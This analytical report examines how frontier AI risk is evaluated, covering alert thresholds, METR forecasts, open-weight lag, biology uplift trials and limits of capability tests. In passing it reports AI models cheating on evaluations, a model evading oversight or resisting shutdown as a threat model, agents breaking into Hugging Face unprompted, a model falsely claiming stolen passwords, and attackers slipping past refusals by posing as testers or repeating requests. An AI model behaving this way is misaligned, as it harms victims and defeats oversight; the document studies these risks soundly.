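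These multiples are rough. A model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous, and a trend in software work is a poor guide to progress in laboratory biology. The measurements are also becoming less dependable. METR (2026) found that its June result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how its evaluators detected and treated cheating.

### Alert thresholds and repeat testing

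Google builds a margin into its tests. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, each critical capability level has an alert threshold, which the company sets "marginally earlier". The alert is meant to prevent a model from passing the critical level unnoticed between one full assessment and the next. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, testers run "early warning evaluations" based on particular threats. They try to give the model the tools and computing power that people are likely to combine with it.
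2. If the model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed.
3. Google prepares a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. If the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead move the alert threshold.
4. Google fully assesses a later version of the model if it is so much more capable that the earlier case for its safety may no longer hold.
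5. If progress speeds up enough to use up the margin, Google may test more often or adjust the threshold.

Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025. This required Google to prepare a response plan but did not bar it from releasing the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, also reached that threshold but not the critical level, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' documents.

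If one model after another crosses the alert threshold, a new alert is little help in judging how close the danger is. Google can move the threshold, but its framework gives no figure for the margin, so outsiders can't tell whether a change restores the margin or only stops the alerts. If capability doubled every four months, a six-month warning would require an alert at about a third of the critical level, which is hard to reconcile with "marginally earlier". It is somewhat reassuring that Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safety and security measures before its models reach critical levels, as part of ordinary development.

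In April 2026 Google also introduced "tracked capability levels" for harms that would be significant but not severe. One level covers models that understand their situation and evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google can't rule out that they would significantly undermine human control. Once a model reaches that level, Google periodically reassesses the risk, including the risk from Google's own use of the model.

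Other assessments, such as Anthropic's Risk Reports, happen on a regular schedule. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists one round of risk assessments from February to March 2026 and another from August to October. Regular assessments can catch a series of small improvements that would not individually have prompted a new test. But if capability doubles every four months, it nearly triples between tests six months apart, so tests should be more frequent when progress speeds up.

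### METR's forecasts for OpenAI's models

METR has used forecasts to judge whether any model a company is likely to build in the coming months would be dangerous. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) presents its evaluation of GPT-5 as an advance in assessing the danger from "near-future models" as well as from GPT-5 itself. METR was mainly concerned with two abilities that might lead to AI systems taking control from people. One was speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold, and the other was "rogue replication", in which an AI system obtains the resources it needs to run without humans and prevents anyone from shutting it down. Either ability could cause harm inside a company before the model is released.

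METR assessed whether "further incremental development" of GPT-5 would produce either ability. It defined this as an improvement no greater than the one from o3 to GPT-5, without important changes in design, and concluded that it was very unlikely to do so. METR later recognised that this definition risked circularity. Finding that small improvements are safe does not show how soon a large one will arrive.

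Its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max therefore covered a period of time, the next six months. METR made the forecast in these steps:

1. It measured the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The 95% confidence interval ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.
2. It resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible time horizons for the model and growth rates for OpenAI's models.
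3. It projected each combination forward as though the model had existed 60 days earlier, since OpenAI might have had something equally capable in internal use by then.
4. It took the 97.5th percentile of the projections for each date. For April 2026 this worst case was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured horizon.
5. It raised the upper limit to 20 hours to allow for other reasonable ways of doing the calculation.

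METR then argued that even a model with a 20-hour horizon would probably lack both abilities. It would fail about half the time at tasks that take an expert 20 hours, such as writing an efficient program to play a complicated form of noughts and crosses. It would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks about a quarter as long.

Speeding up research tenfold would require almost complete automation. If checking and correcting a model's code takes more than a tenth of the time a person would need to write it, the work can't go ten times faster, even if the model writes instantly. Rogue replication would require a model to work reliably while police and fraud investigators tried to stop it.

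METR had also found that models generally did worse in ordinary work than in its tests. Some could solve hour-long programming problems but made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. In a trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

This method is better for ruling out danger than for proving it. METR made pessimistic assumptions and still got a result below the level it considered dangerous. A worst case of 60 hours would have shown only that METR could not rule out the danger, because most of the projections would have been much lower.

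The reassurance was also limited. The top of the confidence interval for the existing model was 4.7 times the bottom, so METR's uncertainty about that model's abilities was greater than six months of growth on either trend. METR assumed no major breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power, and it had been making such projections for only about eight months. It also relied on assurances from OpenAI that it had not independently verified. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, although METR reports that the company's review did not change its findings. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

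### Models that nobody can withdraw

The developer of a closed model can correct many of its own mistakes by improving a filter, banning a user or taking the model offline. It permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, and the safeguards that remain may be weak. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from China, and reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that the model occasionally refused a hacking task, but testers got past this by repeating the request a few times.

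An invented example shows how much irreversibility matters. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and four more months of testing would settle the question but cost users $300 million. If the model is dangerous and closed, with its weights kept private, attackers do $1 billion of damage before the developer withdraws it. If it is dangerous and open, with its weights public, copies stay in circulation and the damage reaches $10 billion. The expected damage from releasing now is therefore $50 million for a closed model and $500 million for an open one. Waiting costs more than the first and less than the second, so the developer should release the closed version immediately and keep the weights private until the tests are finished.

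The same reasoning applies to defenders, because a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model may soon appear in an open one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and AISI have both estimated the lag between closed and open models by finding how much earlier a closed model matched the best open ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes a later estimate for cyber abilities alone.

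| Estimate | What it compares | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, from many benchmarks | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI had measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so by its measure the lag has narrowed. But Epoch AI's average lag for general capability rose slightly over a similar period.

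AISI's estimate is based largely on GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber operations at its release, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

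OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with the extra safeguards that its High rating required. Four months later, anyone could download a model that did about as well on AISI's short tasks. If the lag stayed at four to seven months, an open model comparable to GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027. AISI warns against relying on such an extrapolation, because its measurements don't show whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

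The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare, but often not enough. Suppose a hospital needs twelve months to replace vulnerable software, and open models trail closed ones by five months. To finish before open models have the dangerous ability, the hospital would have to start seven months before any closed model had it. There would be no dangerous model to test at that point, so the hospital could only act on a forecast.

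Even a quick security fix can create a temporary danger. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. The model succeeded against six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### Restricting a model for what its successors may do

The main objection to early action is that it restricts a harmless model because of what its successors may do. A security team might lose a useful tool because of an ability that no model yet has. The successors will have their own tests before release, and the forecast of their abilities may be wrong. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies must also consider the benefits to defenders.

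Precautions can also compound. If a company halves its threshold because its tests may miss something, halves it again because it can't rule out the capability, and halves it once more to leave time for preparation, it will act at an eighth of the level it considers dangerous. If the capability doubles every seven months, the company will act 21 months early. Each step may be reasonable, but together they could keep a useful model off the market for almost two years.

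Supporters of early action reply that a forecast need only trigger preparation. A company can build filters, tighten security and warn software makers while it keeps selling the current model without new restrictions. It would restrict a model only if tests showed, or could not rule out, that the model had reached the threshold. Google's alert thresholds mostly work this way.

Preparation can be worthwhile even if the forecast is probably wrong. Suppose preparing costs $10 million, and a company caught unprepared would have to delay its next model at a cost of $500 million. Preparing pays if there is more than a 2% chance that the next model will reach the threshold, even without counting any harm to the public. Withdrawing the current model on the same evidence would be much harder to justify.

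The reply does not apply to open-weight models, because a developer can't restrict the weights after publishing them. The developer therefore has to consider what people will be able to do with the model after training it further and giving it better tools. The complaint about successors is much weaker here, because the forecast concerns the model the developer wants to release.

Withholding a model's weights also keeps them from defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions. In the same article, an opponent of releasing dangerous capabilities replies that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Giving defenders early access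 to the best closed models would address part of Delangue's concern without making the weights public, though defenders would depend on the developer for access.

A company that prepares safeguards in advance also needs a rule for what to do if a model gains the capability before the safeguards are ready. Forecasting the capability doesn't protect anyone if the company would release the model anyway. Someone must be prepared to delay the release, and they can base that decision on tests of the finished model.

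## Do dangerous test results mean that people could cause harm?

Delaying a release because of a test result makes sense only if the result is a good guide to what people could do with the model. Researchers have studied this link most closely in biology. Since early 2025, models have outscored experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, novices who could use models were no more likely to finish the main series of tasks than novices who had only the internet. There is evidence that the written tests overstate the danger and that the trial understated it.

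### Written tests and written plans

On the Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025, virologists who could search the internet averaged about 22% on troubleshooting questions matched to their own specialties, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. Because the virologists scored low even with internet access, the model's lead is hard to dismiss as textbook recall.

But whoever wrote each question had already done some of the work a novice would have to do, by noticing a problem, picking out the relevant details and describing them in technical terms. A novice may not realise that their experiment is failing, let alone know what to ask.

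In uplift trials, participants have to work out their own questions. Anthropic ran one before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants, recruited through two contracting firms, worked in groups of 8 to 10 and had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. The control group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers Anthropic and six other developers, and lists no human uplift trials by the other six.

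In a trial, participants with access to Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as the control group. In the model's system card, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold, from rule-in tests, which can show that it has crossed one. Rule-in tests are harder to run and typically involve trials with people. This trial did not establish whether the model was below the threshold or had crossed it, and Anthropic added its stronger safeguards as a precaution.

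With groups this small, one or two unusually good plans could change the average a lot. The graders were also marking written plans, and a plan can earn most of the marks but still contain a mistake that would make it fail. Anthropic had reported in March 2025 that even the best plan written with an earlier model contained critical mistakes. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) started from Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 and asked whether developers' tests capture what an amateur could do.

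Later studies of written work found larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Some sets allowed up to 13 hours. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. However, they often did worse than the models alone, failing to use all of the models' ability even though the whole task was on a screen.

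AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those with access to AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", but odds are successes divided by failures, not the probability of success. If 30% of people succeeded without a model, 4.7 times the odds would mean 67% succeeded with one, only 2.2 times as many. AISI also judged feasibility mainly with a ten-point rubric and tested only a selection of the instructions in a laboratory.

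### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported a trial in which novices did the physical work. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. All had four hours of training in using AI models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 to use models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

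The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For the second group, the organisers blocked all known AI tools, including the AI answers in search results. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that represent the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The organisers set the goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

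| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, participants who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | n/a | n/a | 1.42 |

The groups differed by one person on the main outcome. Only the cell culture task showed a sign of a real benefit. The difference on that task just missed the usual standard for statistical significance across all participants (P = 0.059) but met it among regular attenders (P = 0.025). Participants with models finished the task about six days earlier. But the researchers compared the groups on several tasks and in two populations, so chance could have produced one result of this size.

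Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. This model produced the 1.42-fold estimate for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes both a moderate hindrance and a large benefit, although the estimated probability of some benefit was about 85%. For the core tasks, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

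The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step in a task has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead can persist through the rest. Still, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as a positive trend, which seems fair. Models probably helped novices get started and get further, but there is no evidence that they helped more novices finish.

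The other public trial of this kind, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, was a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with at most ten participants, far too few to show whether the larger trial's result was typical.

### Why the models helped less than their scores suggested

One explanation is that novices lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that people get from practice and find hard to put into words. They had to handle unfamiliar equipment and judge by eye whether their cells were healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests they needed to see the work done. But lack of practice was evidently a smaller barrier to cell culture than many people had assumed. Experts had expected it to be difficult to learn without a teacher, yet more than half of the participants without models succeeded at it.

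Another explanation is that novices used the models badly. They may not have recognised a wrong answer or known what to ask next, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture of their work. But participants who used the models more or uploaded more pictures did no better at cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

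The models also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in November 2026 for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They focused on one step of the DNA task that participants could do entirely on a computer: choosing the right pieces from a set the organisers supplied.

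Notebooks showed that, of the 60 participants with models who requested materials, 27 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. Only the other 29 could have completed the task, and 12 of them did, an apparent success rate at the bench of 41%. The original analysis suggested a rate of 21% because it counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right materials. Many had requested several pieces, of which only some were right.

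The higher figure may overestimate how well novices in general would do, since people who got the computer step right may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even so, the reanalysis makes it much less plausible that poor manual skill explains most of the failures. It also fits AISI's 2025 finding that models could look up DNA sequences but had trouble putting them together correctly.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If the main obstacle was a lack of practical skill, a model with better answers will help only a little until it can also watch people work and correct them. But if the main obstacle was bad advice, the next model may remove it even if its users are no more skilled.

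### What the trial can exclude

A standard formula gives the number of people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference, with the usual 5% false-alarm rate:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without models and p₂ the success rate with them. With p₁ at 6.6%, the formula gives these group sizes:

| True success rate with models | Increase | People needed in each group |
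|---|---|---|
| 22% | 3.3 times | 77 |
| 13.2% | 2 times | about 320 |
| 9.2% | 1.4 times | about 1,640 |

A trial with about 76 people in each group could therefore reliably detect only a rise in the success rate to roughly 22% or more. It would probably have missed a doubling. Hong and colleagues similarly calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

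The researchers had planned for a stronger test. They had assumed that 18.8% of participants would succeed without models and 40.4% with them, but the tasks were much harder than their advisers and pilot runs had suggested. The test was weak in large part because so few participants succeeded. In cell culture, 55% succeeded without models, and for a task like that, a trial with groups of the same size could detect a rise to about 76%, which is only 1.4 times as high.

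The formula describes what the trial could be expected to find before anyone saw the data, and the actual results rule out somewhat more. With 4 successes among 77 people, the true success rate for similar novices using the same models is unlikely to be above about 13%, well below the 27% that forecasters predicted in a survey before the results were known. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models could not guide even a quarter of similar novices through this work in eight weeks.

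The result is weak evidence against a smaller effect. Participants were given a laboratory and materials, and they did the tasks separately, while a real attacker would have to combine them into one project. But an attacker might work for longer than eight weeks, or already know how to get good answers from a model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

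### What newer models may have changed

No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published, so the evidence on how much these models help novices is indirect. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the errors that had held back participants in the original trial, and that they coped better with badly written questions. They think a new trial could find greater uplift. That is reasonable, but those participants might still have made other mistakes once they had the right advice.

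*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a benchmark from the company Gamow Labs, gives some reason for caution. It tested AI agents on the records of 20 real research projects, up to a point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. (It is unrelated to LAB-Bench, an older test that models soon mastered.) GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. They often had the necessary knowledge, since a one-sentence hint could bring it out.

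A novice would need help with this kind of decision. But the criteria were based on what the scientists had decided, and another choice might sometimes have been just as good. The projects also came from drug discovery and genomics, where researchers are looking for something new, which is harder than following an established method.

OpenAI has tried to make written tests more like ordinary laboratory work. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw data, including unclear images and results from failed experiments. Such a test may predict usefulness better than questions based on tidy figures from scientific papers, but it still doesn't involve a person doing the lab work.

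There is more evidence on whether models help trained people, but it also comes from written work. In a 2026 trial at Anthropic, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on plans for a biological catastrophe when they had models and 0.37 when they had only the internet. Graders considered none of the plans fully workable. The novice trial can't show how much a model would help people with laboratory training, because they already have the practical skills and can recognise many bad answers.

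Transformer also reports that internal studies at AISI found that novices with access to models could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks. This does not by itself show uplift, because some of them might have succeeded without a model. In Active Site's trial, five people completed the core tasks with no AI help. AISI had not yet published enough detail for outsiders to compare success with and without a model.

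### Attempts, assistance and completed harm

Records of how people have used released models avoid some of these problems, because nobody has to invent a task to stand in for real use. But a report of misuse may describe a request for help, useful help from the model, or completed harm. Evidence of a request does not show that the model gave useful help or that harm followed, and even a completed attack does not show that the attacker needed the model.

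In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that, since the summer of 2025, hundreds of ChatGPT users had asked how to make poisons or biological weapons. Most of the questions were about poisons, according to OpenAI (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). Poisons are a serious danger, but rarely on the scale that catastrophic-risk laws cover.

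The report contains some evidence that ChatGPT helped users seeking dangerous information. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, some users received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. *WSJ*, a summary by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, describes how specialists in biology and counterterrorism later reviewed conversations and judged some answers lethally accurate. Both groups were judging text, however, and Active Site's trial showed that good instructions can still leave people far from a finished product. These accounts don't report that anyone made a weapon.

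It is also hard to tell how many users were serious. One person who asked about a poison later wrote that he intended to kill his parents. Others may have been curious or testing the chatbot's limits. According to *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, another Romanian account, the newspaper said it could not tell which conversations were real attempts. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not inform the authorities, and no federal law required it to. As a result, there was no police investigation that might have revealed who had materials, a target or a plan.

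The figure of "hundreds" is therefore a poor estimate of the number of attackers. It includes people who would never have attempted an attack, and it leaves out people who disguised their requests well enough to escape notice or used an open-weight model on their own computers. AI companies' threat reports have the same gaps, since a company can describe only the misuse it has detected.

Evidence of completed harm is stronger in cybersecurity. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to spy on about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. The operators got past the model's safeguards partly by claiming that they were running legitimate security tests. Anthropic estimated that the model had carried out 80 to 90% of the work, with people making a handful of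 important decisions.

This case includes an attempt, substantial assistance and some completed harm. It does not show how much the model added to the attackers' abilities, because a well-funded spying agency can break into networks without one. The model most likely helped by letting a few people attack many targets at once. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Anthropic published few technical details that outsiders could use to check its account, and the company benefits from appearing vigilant and from showing that its models are capable.

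Test scores are probably a better guide to danger in cybersecurity than in biology. A model that can break into a practice network can take the same kinds of action against a real one, without needing a novice to carry them out. Practice networks usually have weaker defences than real ones, so the match is imperfect. But the break-in at Hugging Face showed that models could attack a real company even when nobody had asked them to, and there is no comparable case in biology.

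The lack of any AI-assisted catastrophe so far is weak evidence about rare events. If models had raised the yearly chance of a disaster to 2%, there would still be a 96% chance of seeing none in two years. The record is better evidence about frequent harms such as fraud and data theft, because a large effect should eventually show up in the number of victims.

### Which trial would change minds

People who weigh risks against benefits can use the laboratory result to revise their estimates, as some forecasters have. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and people with good forecasting records before and after the results came out. They asked about the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did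 $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 who answered both times, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Even after this drop in the estimate of uplift, the safeguard in the earlier invented example would be worth buying unless the model's share of the risk were tiny. That safeguard cost $20 million a year and halved the risk. Against a loss of $1 trillion, it would be worth the money if the model's own contribution to the yearly risk were above 0.004%, which is a fiftieth of the forecasters' 0.2%. A smaller estimate of uplift could more easily change the decision to withhold a model, because withholding costs far more.

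Whether a developer with fixed thresholds could have cleared the mid-2025 models depends on how much help it had decided beforehand to count as "meaningful". The interval for a typical task extends to a 2.62-fold increase, so the developer could not have cleared them if its threshold was a twofold increase, but could have if it was a fivefold increase.

The trial's results most favor those who would count only marginal risk. Its control group had no AI tools, so the trial measured the combined effect of all the leading models of mid-2025. If they added little as a group, any one of them probably added less. Pearl's article likewise suggests that reliable books are probably still more dangerous than AI models. But the argument from the trial depends on the trial's ability to detect an effect, and applying it to 2026 models would require new evidence. To measure a 2026 model's marginal risk,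 researchers would also need a comparison group using the best open-weight model already available.

Those who favour acting early point out that the result was out of date almost as soon as it appeared. In a METR post (2026), one of the trial's co-authors counts four new frontier models released during the trial. The co-author recommends running a large trial about every six months and using the results to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model, as long as developers can still tighten a model's safeguards after its release.

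A more decisive trial would use current models and teach participants to get the most out of them. It would need about 320 people in each group to detect a doubling of a 6.6% success rate. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, so a much larger one would be hard to organise. METR thinks the shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. Researchers could run a cheaper trial by choosing a main outcome that about half of the participants can achieve and deciding in advance how large an effect would count as dangerous. They would then have to show that achieving this easier outcome predicts success at the whole sequence.

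Such a trial would still provide little evidence about trained biologists or teams of experts, who may reach a dangerous level of ability first. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when the task is to do something new. A developer mainly worried about novel weapons should put more weight on a small study of experts than on a large study of students.

Parry and colleagues also asked what their forecasters would conclude from a repeat of the novice trial. If 25% of people with models succeeded and 5% of those without, the median estimate of the yearly outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. The risk rises more slowly than laboratory success because an attacker also faces other obstacles. After seeing the first trial's results, the forecasters expected only 7% of people with models to succeed in a 2026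 repeat. A trial of the original size could not distinguish 7% from 5%, but it would probably detect a rise to 25%. Such a rise would give nearly everyone in this dispute a reason to take the written scores more seriously.

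## Do the tests find the most a model can do?

Test scores can overstate or understate the danger of what people could do with a model. A model may score low because it lacks an ability or because the testers did too little to bring it out. A developer who clears a model because it seems too weak to be dangerous is relying on the testers having tried hard enough. An attacker may use more computing power than the testers did, build better software around the model or try more often. If the model has open weights, the attacker can also train it further.

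### How extra effort raises a score

The best measurements concern computing power. Testers usually stop a model working on a long task after it has read and written a fixed number of tokens (words or parts of words). In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the leading models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a human expert roughly 2 hours when they were limited to 2.5 million tokens per task. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance of completing tasks that take an expert roughly 14 hours.

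A token limit stops models on the hardest tasks first, because tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. For about 8% of AISI's self-contained hacking tasks, models succeeded only when they had at least 10 million tokens.

The effect varies between subjects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 more tokens than testers usually allow.

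| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks in a computer terminal) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
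| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software were small because testers already let models use many tokens there. In medicine testers usually allow very few, but allowing hundreds of times as many made almost no difference. Testers therefore can't correct an old score by adding a standard amount for extra computing.

Scores also rose by 6 to 17 points, depending on the test, when McFadyen and colleagues let the models submit more than one answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions multiplied the score by 1.39 when the models got no feedback and by 2.03 when they learned whether each answer was right.

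These scores give credit if any of the answers is correct, which is fair only if the user can tell which one is correct. A hacker usually knows at once whether an attack has worked, but someone following a model's laboratory instructions may need days to find out, and each failure uses up materials. A test that allows one attempt is therefore more likely to understate the danger in hacking than in biology.

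The software around a model can matter as much as the number of attempts. ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar puzzles to test how efficiently a model learns. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test's standard software and 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. A dangerous-capability test run only with standard software could underestimate a model's abilities by just as much.

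Further training can turn an occasional success into a regular one, so testers looking for an upper limit may count a task as passed if the model succeeds once in ten attempts. Training can also hide ability, because a model trained to refuse hacking tasks scores zero on them however capable it is. Presumably for this reason, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the finished one.

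Researchers disagree about where the gains from extra computing stop. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on simulated attacks and observed no plateau. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI-risk research institute MIRI, found that performance levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens in every period it covered, though that number has grown over time. Clearing a model depends mainly on whether its own score had stopped rising when the testers stopped. If it was still rising, the score shows only the least the model can do. AISI is now trying to work out the smallest computing budget that gives an informative result.

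### What ten failures prove

Suppose a model fails a task ten times out of ten. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of ten failures is (1 − p)¹⁰. This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, testers can rule out only success rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. A model with that success rate would succeed at least once in another ten attempts 95% of the time, so the testers can't rule out that someone who tries as often as they did will succeed.

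| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For large numbers of attempts, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts.

AISI's "The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had each failed in all ten of their attempts, with the same limit of 100 million tokens. Those failures did not show that either model was incapable of completing the attack, since a model that succeeds one time in ten would still fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

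AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the first version. These samples are too small to show that the success rate doubled. Three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from about 26% to 88%. Partial progress is more informative. The first version averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

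Better evidence that the later version had improved comes from a second simulated attack, on industrial equipment, which it completed in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that attack before. The earlier version got stuck in the ordinary office network that the attacker has to cross first, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

Running more attempts can't make up for a token limit that is too low. No model that AISI tested completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who allowed 10 million per attempt could have seen 300 attempts fail and correctly concluded that the success rate at that limit was below about 1%. The tester still couldn't have inferred what an attacker with 100 million tokens could do.

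The simulated network is also much easier to attack than a well-run real one. The model starts with access to the network, which is small and vulnerable. The network has no defenders and lacks some common security tools, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. So AISI can't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. AISI plans to build versions of the network with monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack.

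A test against an easy target is more useful for clearing a model than for showing that it is dangerous. If a model repeatedly fails against an undefended network, even with plenty of tokens and good tools, it will probably fail against a defended one too. If it succeeds, we still don't know how much defences would have hindered it.

### When a test runs out of hard tasks

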